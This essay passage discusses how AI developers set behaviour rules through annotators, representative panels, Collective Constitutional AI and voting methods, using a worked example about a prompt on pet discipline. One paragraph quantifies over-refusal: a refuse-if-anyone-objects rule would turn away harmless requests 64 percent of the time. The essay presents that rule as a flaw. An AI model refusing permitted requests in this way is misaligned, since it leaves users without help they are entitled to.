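Treating annotators as an extension of the developer's own judgment also makes the developer easier to hold accountable, because, as Coyne points out, the developer remains fully responsible for the results. Letting annotators supply evidence or exercise authority spreads some of that responsibility. It also allows a developer to claim that the public made a decision even though the developer chose the annotators, wrote their instructions and overruled them when they disagreed.

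A bad rule, though, causes the same mistakes in every conversation. Ali and colleagues object that methods based on fixed principles bypass human disagreement and can enforce a narrow set of values. Coyne warns of elitism and paternalism when a few designers make decisions that affect everyone. Even a simple rule, such as refusing whenever any annotator thinks a request is unsafe, can have unwelcome effects. If 5 percent of people would object to a harmless request, a panel of twenty would have a 64 percent chance of including at least one of them.

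People who study social choice, which concerns how groups turn individual preferences into joint decisions, accept the need for a rule but ask who chose it and how. A developer could agree in advance to follow the decision of a representative panel. Coyne describes a version called Collective Constitutional AI, in which an outside group chosen to be representative writes the principles and an AI model applies them.

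The developer would have to publish the voting method before the vote, because the method can determine which rule wins. Suppose 100 people vote on three rules for the pet prompt: refuse without explanation, explain the objection and suggest other training methods, or list mild forms of physical discipline.

| People | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Refuse | Explain | List |
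| 35 | List | Explain | Refuse |
| 25 | Explain | Refuse | List |

If only first choices count, "refuse" wins with 40 votes. But in head-to-head comparisons, "explain" would beat "refuse" by 60 to 40 and "list" by 65 to 35. A developer who chose the counting method after seeing these votes could therefore choose which rule wins.

An open vote doesn't guarantee a good rule. The panel still leaves out the animals, and its members may be wrong about how physical discipline affects them. Veterinary evidence should settle that factual question before the panel votes on what the model should do. Not every dispute justifies a panel. Coyne would leave matters of style mostly to developers, who have a legitimate interest in how their products sound, and would seek democratic input on political controversies. A developer can therefore let users choose how technical an explanation should be and still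 apply one rule about hurting animals.

Once the panel has chosen a rule, the developer can keep a record of the opposing votes and the reasons for them while training the model to follow it. If most of the opposition came from people who train working dogs, for example, the developer would know to consult them before revising the rule.
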